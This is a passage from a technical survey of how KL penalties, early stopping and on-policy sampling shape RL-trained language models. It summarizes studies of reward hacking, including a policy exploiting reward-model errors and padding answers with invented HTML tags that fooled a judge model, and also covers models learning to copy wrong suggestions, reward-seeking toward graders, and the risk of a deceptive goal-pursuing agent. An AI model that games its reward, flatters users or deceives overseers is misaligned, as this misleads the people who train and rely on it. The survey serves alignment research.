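However, when rewards are normally distributed, the policies on the ideal path follow the relation at any divergence, so a straight line is compatible with a policy that has moved far from the original policy. The change per token may still be small. A divergence of 50 nats spread over a 200-token response is 0.25 nats per token, but the whole response is then typically e^50 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one.

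These runs ended mostly for reasons unrelated to β. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy scored higher on the reward model used for training than on the other, a sign that it was exploiting the first model's errors. Some runs also became unstable, especially with smaller models, and the researchers stopped them early.

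### Unpenalized training compared with imitation

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, removed the penalty and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. For each task they trained many models with different settings, to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

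Reinforcement learning left the models' older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning eroded them. On the chemistry task, it also reached the same accuracy with a much smaller divergence from the starting model. (The divergence here is KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite order from the usual penalty.)

A slower optimizer is an unlikely explanation. The language-model runs used learning rates of 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning and 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning. These ranges overlap, and both are well above the 10⁻⁶ common in large runs. Rounding did not limit performance either. In 16-bit training many weights appeared not to change, but when Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32 bits, this sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. This supports the view that rounding produced the "small subnetworks" that earlier work reported.

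Moving less than supervised fine-tuning is fairly easy, though. The supervised models had to imitate text written by DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and that text may be very unlikely under the starting policy. Reinforcement learning could use any response that earned the reward.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried two intermediate methods on the chemistry task to find out which part of reinforcement learning made the model move less. The first trained the model only on its own current correct answers, and the model moved about as little as it did with GRPO. The second used both good and bad examples from fixed data, and it behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The smaller movement therefore came from training on fresh samples of the model's own responses.

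### A toy run that converged

None of this rules out early stopping, because reinforcement learning on a language model takes too much compute to run easily to convergence. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a small task, ParityMNIST, in which a three-layer network is given a handwritten digit and has to output any digit with the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much of that skill it lost.

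One supervised version trained the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Suppose that, for an even digit, the starting network already gives each of the five correct answers a probability of 1/5. Training it to always answer 0 then produces a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.6 nats, from the starting network, even though its answers were already correct. Reinforcement learning doesn't favor this change, because all five answers earn the same reward.

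Even at convergence in the toy task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy, so neither a KL penalty nor early stopping can explain the difference there.

In a third kind of training, the researchers calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting network's own for each picture, and drew supervised labels from it. This distribution takes the network's original probabilities for the correct digits and rescales them to add up to 1. Networks trained on these "oracle" labels kept more of their old skill than those trained by reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning tends toward nearby solutions but doesn't reliably find the nearest one.

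### The theorem about the nearest solution

Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training without a penalty converges to the closest successful policy. The setting has a finite set of responses and a reward of 0 or 1. Each iteration has two steps:

- Keep only the correct responses from the current policy. This gives the perfectly successful distribution q with the smallest KL(q‖π).
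- Fit the policy to q as closely as the model allows.

If the possible policies form an exponential family that includes a perfect policy, repeating these steps leads to the perfect policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref). When any distribution is allowed, that policy is the reference policy restricted to its correct responses, which is also the limit of π* as β approaches zero. A run that followed the theorem would therefore end at the KL-regularized optimum for a vanishingly small penalty. Its KL divergence from the reference would be −log p nats, where p is the starting success rate.

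Neural networks don't generally satisfy the geometric condition, as the researchers acknowledge. The theorem also assumes that each iteration fits q fully, or with errors that quickly become negligible, whereas a real update is one small gradient step. This difference matters even when each response has its own logit.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a prompt with probability 0.6, a common correct answer with probability 0.3 and a rare correct answer with probability 0.1. The table compares three ways of reaching a 99 per cent success rate.

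| Policy | Wrong | Common correct | Rare correct | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest policy | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary gradient, very small steps | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Imitation of the rare answer | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

The ordinary gradient favours common responses, so the common correct answer displaces the rare one. With further training, the rare answer's probability approaches zero and the divergence approaches 1.20 nats. The resulting policy is much nearer to the reference than one that imitates the rare answer, but it isn't the nearest successful policy and has lost variety that π* would keep. This agrees with the oracle experiment and with the loss of entropy in unpenalized reasoning runs.

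### Fresh samples and forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty by running GRPO with β = 0.05 and with no penalty. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

Removing the KL penalty left the tradeoff between gains on the new task and losses elsewhere about the same, except when Llama models were trained on instruction-following. Replacing GRPO with plain REINFORCE slowed learning but preserved other abilities nearly as well. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute this preservation to training on samples from the current model, as do Shenfeld and colleagues.

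They are less convinced that divergence explains forgetting. The next table shows their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each cell gives KL(π_ref‖π) in nats, followed by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points. "Self-imitation" means supervised training on correct responses sampled once from the starting model.

| Target task | Self-imitation | Imitation of a 70B model | GRPO, β = 0.05 |
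|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| General knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO moved least from the reference model on every task. But on Countdown it moved 34.9 nats and lost almost none of its old abilities, whereas self-imitation on general knowledge moved 3 nats and lost 14 points. Across all the measured runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. A model that keeps its old abilities therefore hasn't necessarily stayed close to its reference on the new task, and the unpenalized runs support a claim about forgetting more directly than one about KL.

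The self-imitation column also suggests that the target distribution is not all that matters. Correct responses from the starting model are samples from the nearest successful policy, the same kind of target that worked best in ParityMNIST. Yet training on them moved the model much further than GRPO did. A likely reason is that the model fitted the particular responses in the data, at most five per prompt, instead of the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each epoch, most of the forgetting disappeared.

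Fresh sampling doesn't always keep a policy close to its starting point. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, reinforcement learning preserved the old behaviour when the new target was near something the policy already did, but began to lose it as the distance grew.

These experiments were also short by the standards of the table at the start of this section, with only two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples. They are good evidence that a penalty is unnecessary in runs of that length, but weak evidence about runs that continue for thousands of updates.

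### When removing the penalty does harm

Training without a penalty goes wrong often enough that some researchers treat bad outcomes as normal. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that without a KL term, models in its experiments tended to collapse toward a single high-scoring text. The paper's method, also called SuperHF, replaces PPO with repeated supervised training. It samples a group of responses, keeps the best and fine-tunes on it, with a penalty for divergence from the starting model. The penalty lowered the reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking, measured by how similar the model's outputs had become to one another.

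This evidence applies only partly to PPO. SuperHF penalizes KL(π_ref‖π), which discourages the policy more strongly than PPO's penalty does from no longer producing responses that the reference model gives. Mukobi and colleagues also found that 37 per cent of the PPO-based runs in their hyperparameter sweeps diverged and only 15 per cent increased their reward. Because the sweeps covered several settings, a weak KL penalty may not have been the cause. These failures show that some PPO runs end because they break down, and any usable checkpoint from such a run must be an early one.

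Ackermann and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics and scored the responses with either a rule that checked the final answer or a small language model as a judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models solved.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
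|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |

When the rule scored the answers, the penalty did not help the larger model and lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. When the judge scored them, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Training without the penalty produced answers with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge wrongly gave these answers high scores.

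In all of these runs, the training algorithm sampled fresh responses for every update, but this did not protect the models from a faulty reward. The algorithm favours the high-scoring responses that are easiest to reach from the current policy, and those can be nonsense if the judge scores nonsense highly. The comparison also shows that a penalty can change the result substantially within an ordinary run, although β was too small to do so in Bai and colleagues' runs.

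### Training past the peak

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. As training continued, the reward on training problems and the length of the responses kept rising, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked and then fell. The model had learned ways of solving the training problems that transferred poorly to new ones. This was not ordinary reward hacking, because the training reward and the AIME accuracy were both based on checking the final answer.

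They then returned to the best checkpoint, made it the new reference policy, and continued training with different values of β. With β = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell, but later. With β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. Two different estimators of the penalty, one with an unbiased gradient, gave much the same result, so GRPO's usual estimator was not the cause.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the direction of the penalty. After 100 further steps, a larger β had greatly reduced KL(π‖π_ref) but had much less effect on KL(π_ref‖π). The policy was using solutions that the reference also produced, but it had abandoned many of the reference's other solutions.

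When β is small, a policy can drop most of its responses with little increase in the optimality gap. Suppose it starts at π* and keeps only a set of responses with total probability s, in their original proportions. Its divergence from π* is then −log s, so the objective falls by −β log s. With β = 0.001, dropping 99 per cent of the probability lowers the objective by 0.005, and noise in the updates could easily outweigh this loss. With β = 0.1, the same change lowers it by 0.46, almost half the reward for a correct answer (if success earns 1 and failure 0). At that strength, the direction of the penalty by itself seems too weak an explanation, and poor generalization from the training problems probably played a larger part.

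If the reference solves a training problem 37 per cent of the time, the optimum for β = 1 solves it 61 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore allows considerable improvement on such problems, yet performance on the AIME stagnated at β = 1. Either training stopped short of this optimum, or the improvement did not carry over to the AIME.

ARMOR adds a correct response from the reference policy to every group of samples and adjusts the probability ratio to match. Training the best DAPO checkpoint this way for 200 more steps raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 37.1 to 43.0 per cent. For Qwen3-8B-Base, 220 more steps raised accuracy from 37.0 to 48.1 per cent. So the model could still learn more after the earlier peak. A team that picked the best DAPO checkpoint would have stopped because validation accuracy had begun to fall, even though moving the policy further would still have increased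 the training objective.

Ackermann and colleagues saw a milder version of this on a broader set of mathematics problems. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problem categories rose from 11.7 to 15.2 per cent in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 by step 1,000. On the easiest fifth, accuracy rose from 83.0 to 87.0 per cent by step 250 and to 87.9 by step 1,000.

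### Changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at changes in a model's internal activations, whereas KL measures changes in its output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers can often link a feature to a recognizable kind of text. Separately trained autoencoders have different dictionaries, so Du and colleagues trained one on the original model and all its checkpoints together. It had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

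One study followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics. Most of the change was in about ten features, and the largest change near the output was more than four times the largest in the early layers. The number of features active both before and after training, divided by the number active at either point, was 0.716. The researchers call this a turnover of about 28 per cent. If the two sets of active features are the same size, training replaced about one feature in six.

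The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around an answer. Adding these features to the original model by hand raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, similar to the trained model's 17.5. Much of the early gain came from putting the answer in the required wrapper. The share of responses that did this rose from 9.2 to 53.3 per cent, while accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8.

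A small internal change can still change the policy considerably. The shift in the use of the wrapper alone implies an average KL(π‖π_ref) of at least 0.6 nats, because grouping responses into two categories can't increase the divergence. The main activation measurements came from the last token of the prompt, so they could miss changes that develop as the model writes. The experiment did not compare KL penalties, so it shows how much the model changed but not what limited the change.

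Progress levelled off during the first run, and Du and colleagues traced the plateau to the falling learning rate. They resumed training from the plateau at a constant rate for 2,000 more steps. Accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8 per cent, compared with 30.0 for the original model in that test, and 98.3 per cent of responses used the wrapper, compared with 10.8 originally. By the same calculation as before, the policy was at least 2.1 nats from its reference, so at least some of the closeness after 600 steps came from the learning-rate schedule.

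How far a model has moved can also depend heavily on the prompts. In one long run, responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model learned to give only the answer. On other problems it still wrote solutions of normal length. Measuring KL on those other problems could have missed the drastic change that a measurement on the training problems would have shown.

Some of the closeness may reflect how good the starting model was. In a related test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training changed the model's most likely answer from wrong to right on 29 problems. The untrained model had solved these problems in 23.5 per cent of individual tries, and had solved each at least once in 64 tries. The nearest policy that always solves them is, on average, at least 1.4 nats away from the starting model. Even a fully trained policy would therefore not have to move far, although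 the true average is higher if the success rates vary between problems.

### Resetting the reference

Ackermann and colleagues note that recent work on reasoning has generally dropped the KL penalty so that models can move further from their starting point. *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, instead kept the penalty and periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. According to Ackermann and colleagues, these resets came when reward had stagnated and were meant to stop the KL term from dominating the reward.

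When the reference is reset to the current policy, the penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets but not its total distance from the original model. In the toy case, a policy at π* for β = 0.5 has stopped moving because every advantage is zero. Once that policy becomes the reference, the deductions disappear, the advantages of A, B and C become −0.83, 0.17 and 1.17, and the policy starts moving toward C.

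The KL in a training log can therefore understate how far the model has moved, because it measures only the distance from the current round's reference. If rewards are normally distributed and each round reaches its optimum, D nats from that round's reference, the model ends k rounds at a distance of k²D from the original. This is because the shifts in average reward add up and KL grows with the square of the total. Eight rounds of 5 nats each would end 320 nats from the original model, although the logged KL never rose above 5. The true figure would usually be smaller, since real rewards have a ceiling and real rounds often stop early. To measure how far a long run has moved, researchers have to compare the final policy with the original model.

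If resetting the reference revives a stalled run, the penalty was probably partly responsible for the stall. With right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, π* reliably solves even problems that the reference rarely solves. A fixed reference therefore leaves plenty of room to improve, and the optimum alone doesn't explain the stall. But a policy also drifts in ways that earn no reward. If it is 20 nats from the reference, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 1, as much as the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. While the reward pushes the policy to solve new problems, the penalty then pushes it to undo old changes, and a reset removes that second pressure.

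Huang and colleagues found signs of this pressure. When they continued training from their best checkpoint with a penalty toward the original base model, performance deteriorated rapidly, so they used the checkpoint itself as the reference. In ARMOR, replacing the reference every 80 to 160 steps also gave higher accuracy than keeping it fixed. This evidence is less direct because ARMOR uses the reference as a source of correct answers and has no KL penalty.

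Resets may also do more than weaken the penalty, since neither a lower β nor a gradually falling one matched them in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries. But resets didn't consistently help on the AlpacaFarm instructions. Their win rate was 17.4 per cent against 16.9 for an ordinary fixed penalty at 0.5 billion parameters, but 27.1 against 27.6 at 1.5 billion and 49.2 against 52.8 at 3 billion. Those runs lasted at most 1,000 gradient steps and stopped early based on win rate, which left less time for resets to make a difference.

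## Whether the closeness is designed or accidental

A trained policy may stay near its reference because developers chose a penalty to keep it there, because the run ended early, or because training on the model's own responses favours nearby solutions. If the penalty sets the distance, extra compute will barely change it, but if the run ended too early for the policy to move further, policies will move further as training budgets grow, perhaps without anyone deciding that they should.

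### Three explanations at their strongest

Developers determine π* when they choose β, the reward and the reference policy, and many also try to control the trained policy's distance from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the policy 6 or 10 nats from the reference. *AlpacaFarm* tuned β together with its stopping rule, and OpenAI used human ratings to choose the final InstructGPT model. Even when a run stops well short of π*, developers usually pick the released model from several runs and checkpoints, and that choice also sets its distance from the reference.

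Small penalties and short runs suggest that the closeness is accidental. With β = 0.001, the penalty in Bai and colleagues' experiments would not have stopped the policy until it had gone at least 25 times as far as it typically went. Most published runs ended at a budget fixed in advance, and a developer can't tell from a budget of 256,000 responses what divergence to expect. Some runs also seem to end while the model is still moving. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied eight models and seven algorithms in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They found that a single dominant direction of change in the weights accounted for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning, and that movement along it grew linearly throughout training.

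Policies might also stay close without any penalty, even in long runs. Training reinforces responses that the model already samples, so it tends to favour solutions near the model's current behaviour. *RL's Razor* proved, under restrictive assumptions, that unpenalized training converges to the nearest successful policy. The objective does not include this preference, but on-policy sampling regularly produces it, and more compute would not remove it. Du and colleagues likewise conclude that training mainly elicits abilities the model already had.

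### Changing β and the number of steps separately

An experiment can separate these explanations by varying β and the number of steps one at a time. The table shows the final KL(π‖π_ref), in nats, for the toy case on the ideal path with η = 0.1.

| | Short run (10 steps) | Long run (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Same β, twice as many steps | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Same steps, half the β | 0.09 | 3.38 |

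In the short training run, doubling the steps more than triples the divergence, while halving β raises it by about a third. In the long training run, doubling the steps barely changes the divergence, while halving β nearly quadruples it.

A simple rule covers intermediate cases if rewards are normally distributed. Let u = ηβt, which measures how far a run has got along the ideal path, and let

f = u / (e^u − 1)

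For small steps, lengthening the run by 1 per cent raises the final KL by about 2f per cent, and lowering β by 1 per cent raises it by about 2(1 − f) per cent. The two effects are equal at u ≈ 1.26. Song and Zhu's safety task corresponded to a u of about 0.4, where doubling the steps would multiply the final KL by about 2.8 and halving β would multiply it by only 1.2.

Sometimes neither change will move the final KL. The policy may have reached a nearby solution that earns all the available reward, or learning may have stalled on prompts where every sampled response fails. The success rate shows which. To check whether on-policy sampling kept a successful policy close, researchers can train the same starting model on a fixed set of correct responses until it reaches the same success rate. If it diverges much more, as it did in several experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and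 colleagues, that would suggest the sampling kept the policy close.

If the learning rate falls to zero at the end of a run, the longer run in this test needs a stretched schedule, because extra steps at a rate of zero do nothing. Researchers also have to switch off any software that adjusts β to hold a target KL, and measure divergence from the original model if the reference changes during training. With a constant learning rate, a few runs with different β are enough, because a log of KL at every step shows where each run would have ended with any smaller budget. Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment had this form. The penalty set the distance from the original model in some runs, and the training budget set it in others.

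This test identifies what fixed the distance, but not whether anyone intended it. If a developer deliberately stops a run when its KL reaches 10 nats, the budget determines the endpoint even though the developer chose it.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is more than a precaution, because it makes training a form of Bayesian inference. They treat π_ref as the prior, the model's distribution over text before it has seen any preferences. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior that Bayes' rule produces from the two. When β is large, the evidence is weak and the posterior stays close to the prior. As β approaches zero, the evidence grows stronger until the posterior keeps only the highest-scoring responses.

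PPO then performs variational inference, which means searching for the distribution closest to a posterior that is too hard to compute. The optimality gap is β times the error of this approximation.

This view separates modelling from inference. Modelling, as Korbak and colleagues call it, means choosing the reward, the prior and β to define the behaviour developers want. Inference means getting a network to produce that behaviour. Either can go wrong without the other, and developers can change the method of inference without changing the target. For example, they can sample from the original model and reject unacceptable responses, which needs no training. On this view, a policy that stays near its reference only because the run was short has an inference error, even if people like its answers.

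Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL term explains why RLHF works. They say that reward maximization degenerates without it, while methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning do well. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes the divergence between the model and a target, with the two distributions in the opposite order, and gets comparable results. The claim about degeneration describes the limit of training, and real runs often end before reaching it. Runs without the penalty that rewarded checked answers have improved models substantially without degenerating, so a short run or on-policy sampling can prevent some of the degeneration that Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing.

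Proponents of the Bayesian account admit that it does not explain why reward rises roughly linearly with √KL, as Bai and colleagues observed. Policies on the ideal path can follow the same pattern, so the account could explain it if the policies that appear during training are themselves posteriors, each based on more evidence than the last.

A more basic objection is that a posterior may be the wrong target. If one answer is best, a developer might want the model to give it every time. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution can be used to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. But developers who want variety could reward it directly. The penalty would then serve only to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, and closeness from any cause might work as well. The cause would still matter to anyone who wants the posterior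 itself.

### Whether an unfinished policy is still a posterior

Every policy on the ideal path is the posterior for some β, so stopping early changes only how much weight the evidence gets. Statisticians call a posterior that discounts its evidence this way "tempered". Judging by the effective β fitted in Song and Zhu's tasks, the policy had given the evidence roughly a third of its full weight.

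Ordinary gradients don't preserve this form. In the toy case, they weighted the evidence for B about three times as heavily as the evidence for C, because B was already more common. The prior therefore counts twice, as the starting point and as a weight on every update.

Under Bayesian updating, two responses with the same reward must keep their original odds, which can be checked without knowing β or Z. In the earlier example with two correct answers, ordinary gradients raised the odds of the common one over the rare one from 3:1 to more than 20:1. Researchers could check this in a real model by comparing the odds of pairs of correct answers before and after training. Reaching full reward does not guarantee that a run will pass this check, and a run stopped early can pass it.

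### Conditioning a predictive model

Evan Hubinger and colleagues base a safety argument on the Bayesian result in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of text that people might observe. A prompt conditions the predictor on a particular text having appeared in the world. Rewards could impose less direct conditions, such as "this text satisfies the following criteria".

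Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that training produces a predictor of this kind, restricted to some condition. The alternative is that training produces an agent that pursues high reward or some other goal. If the hypothesis is true, developers can look for a condition under which prediction is safe. If training has produced an agent, changing the condition may not stop it from pursuing its goal, possibly by deception.

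They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could be wrong. A pretrained model needs some planning machinery to predict people who plan, and reinforcement learning might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Or the condition that the reward implies might be so complicated that training more easily produces a simple agent that works out for itself what earns reward.

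An explicit KL penalty supports the hypothesis most directly, because its optimum is the prior updated on evidence. Hubinger and colleagues write that if this result held in practice, the penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. They count stopping at a KL threshold and PPO's limits on each step as implicit KL regularization. They don't believe the proof covers these implicit kinds, but add that a result about the limit of training is only suggestive for real runs anyway. A policy stopped early on the ideal path is still an exact posterior, so the obstacle is how PPO updates the policy rather than early stopping.

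Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests to them that the difference between explicit and implicit regularization may not matter much. They also call the experiment partly irrelevant, because it measures how much reward a policy earns, while the hypothesis concerns how the policy generalizes. The penalized and unpenalized runs produced different policies, so the experiment only weakly supports treating the two kinds of regularization as interchangeable.

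Mode collapse counts against the exact form of the hypothesis. A trained model often settles on one way of earning reward and stops producing others that are equally good. Hubinger and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining penalizes a model for missing things that people write, whereas RLHF penalizes it for writing things that people would not approve of. But direction can't be the whole explanation when training includes a KL penalty, because KL(π‖π*) and KL(π*‖π) are both zero at π*. A policy that reached the optimum would be as varied as π* whichever one training minimized. If a policy is more collapsed than π*, it has not reached π*, because of the optimizer, the network's limits or an error in the objective.

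A small KL would not establish the hypothesis either, because KL is measured on the outputs for a particular set of prompts. A predictor and an agent could write the same text for those prompts and behave differently on others.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest using the logarithm of a probability as the reward, such as the estimated probability that a text has some property. With β = 1, π* is then the reference distribution conditioned on that property. With β = 0.05, the formula raises the probability to the 20th power, as if 20 independent judges had all confirmed the property. A run with β = 0.05 that stopped early, at an effective β of 1, would match the intended conditional distribution better than one that converged.

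### When the optimum is worse than falling short

Falling short of the optimum helps most when the reward contains large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true utility plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, with no more true utility than the reference policy.

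The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down all the others slightly. Each boosted response scores at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) log (1/P(r > t))

which shrinks to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. Suppose P(r > t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t is a million. The average reward rises by at least 10 for about 0.0003 nats, and 99.999 per cent of the time the policy writes what the reference would have written. For normally distributed rewards with σ = 1, the same gain would cost 50 nats.

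A heavy tail also makes the average of exp(r/β) infinite for every β. Z is then infinite and π* does not exist, so every run ends short of the maximum. Real responses have a limited length, which puts a ceiling on the reward, but π* may still put almost all its probability on a few responses with extreme reward errors. Kwa and colleagues show that conditioning, which keeps only responses above a very high score, fails in a similar way under slightly stronger assumptions.

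Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger one scored highly. Using the best of these in 1 per cent of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimum's true utility keeps growing as β falls if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true utility. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward decline instead, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the utility. In one of their counterexamples, only responses of middling quality have errors, so strong optimization selects middling responses with large errors over excellent ones. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain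 why RLHF has worked so far.

### Protection that runs out

The policies in the theorem have almost zero KL, so stopping at a KL threshold does not rule them out. Early stopping can still help, because gradient training has to find the extreme responses before it can reinforce them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics.

We can see how such protection might end by adding a fourth response, D, to the toy case. The reference policy produces D once in a million tries, and D has a proxy reward of 10 but no true value. The table shows the ideal path without a penalty.

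| Steps | Effective β | Share of D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0001% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

After 10 steps the policy is nearly three times as good as the reference, and after 20 it is almost worthless. A penalty with β = 1 would have kept D at or below 1.8 per cent however long training continued. Without a penalty, training must stop in time to keep D that low, and nothing in the first 10 steps shows that the limit is near. But a penalty doesn't guarantee safety, since β = 0.5 would also lead to the bad outcome.

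The ideal path uses exact updates, whereas a real run has to sample D. If every prompt has a response like D and its probability stays at one in a million, a run of 256,000 responses has a 23 per cent chance of sampling at least one. In a run of 15 million responses, the size of Khatri and colleagues' largest, sampling one is practically certain. PPO's clip and normalized advantages would limit how much a single such sample changes the policy, so the collapse would be slower than in the table.

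Deliberate control of KL can fail too. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy held at a fixed KL, as in Ziegler and colleagues' runs with an adjusted β. They suppose the policy can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits raise the reward, and the policy can offset the KL they add by lowering quality. A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend one for the related reason that it limits the size of the update. But a bounded reward can distort the goal when true value is heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a trading system.

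### Traits that spread along the way

If a run ends in transit, its result depends on what the model learned fastest as well as on what the objective favours. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this affects traits that the reward doesn't mention. Let s be a score for some trait of a response, such as flattery, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

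ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where the covariance runs over responses from the policy before the update. This is the main term of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. (A second term covers traits whose score for a given response changes during training.) A trait spreads if responses that have it become more likely, whether or not it helped to earn the reward.

For a small step on the ideal path, the change in a trait's average level, ΔT, is approximately η times the covariance between reward and trait. With a KL penalty, the reward minus the penalty replaces the reward in this formula. At π* this penalized reward is the same for every response, so the covariance is zero and selection stops. Before the policy reaches π*, the level of a trait depends on the path training takes. For example, if only response B has the trait, the trait appears in 32 per cent of responses at π* for β = 0.5, but in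 63 per cent for the policy trained by ordinary gradient without a penalty to the same KL.

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correctness. They varied how often the suggestion was right and ran 100 updates with three random seeds per setting. When suggestions were right 75 or 90 per cent of the time, two of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, no such habit remained at the end. The summed covariances matched the measured changes to within 0.016.

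Doing the arithmetic would have produced a higher reward than copying. In one setting, a policy that always copies is right 75 per cent of the time, while the same model trained without suggestions reached 99 per cent. The runs that copied therefore stopped far from the best policy available. Copying was probably easier to learn. Once a model copies every time, all its responses to a question get the same reward and the gradient vanishes, so more training steps might not have helped.

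Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation accounts for changes between checkpoints but does not predict them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the causes of unwanted traits.

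Reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will score highly instead of about the task, is a particular concern. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate if training is varied enough, even when the starting policy rarely does it. Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning made versions of OpenAI's o3 side more with their grader, but vigji (2026) did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

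The starting policy also influences these outcomes. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how reinforcement learning can favor strategies that are already common at the start. Geodesic therefore studies the model just before reinforcement learning. A policy that ends close to its reference model will keep many of that model's traits, including any that a longer run would have removed.
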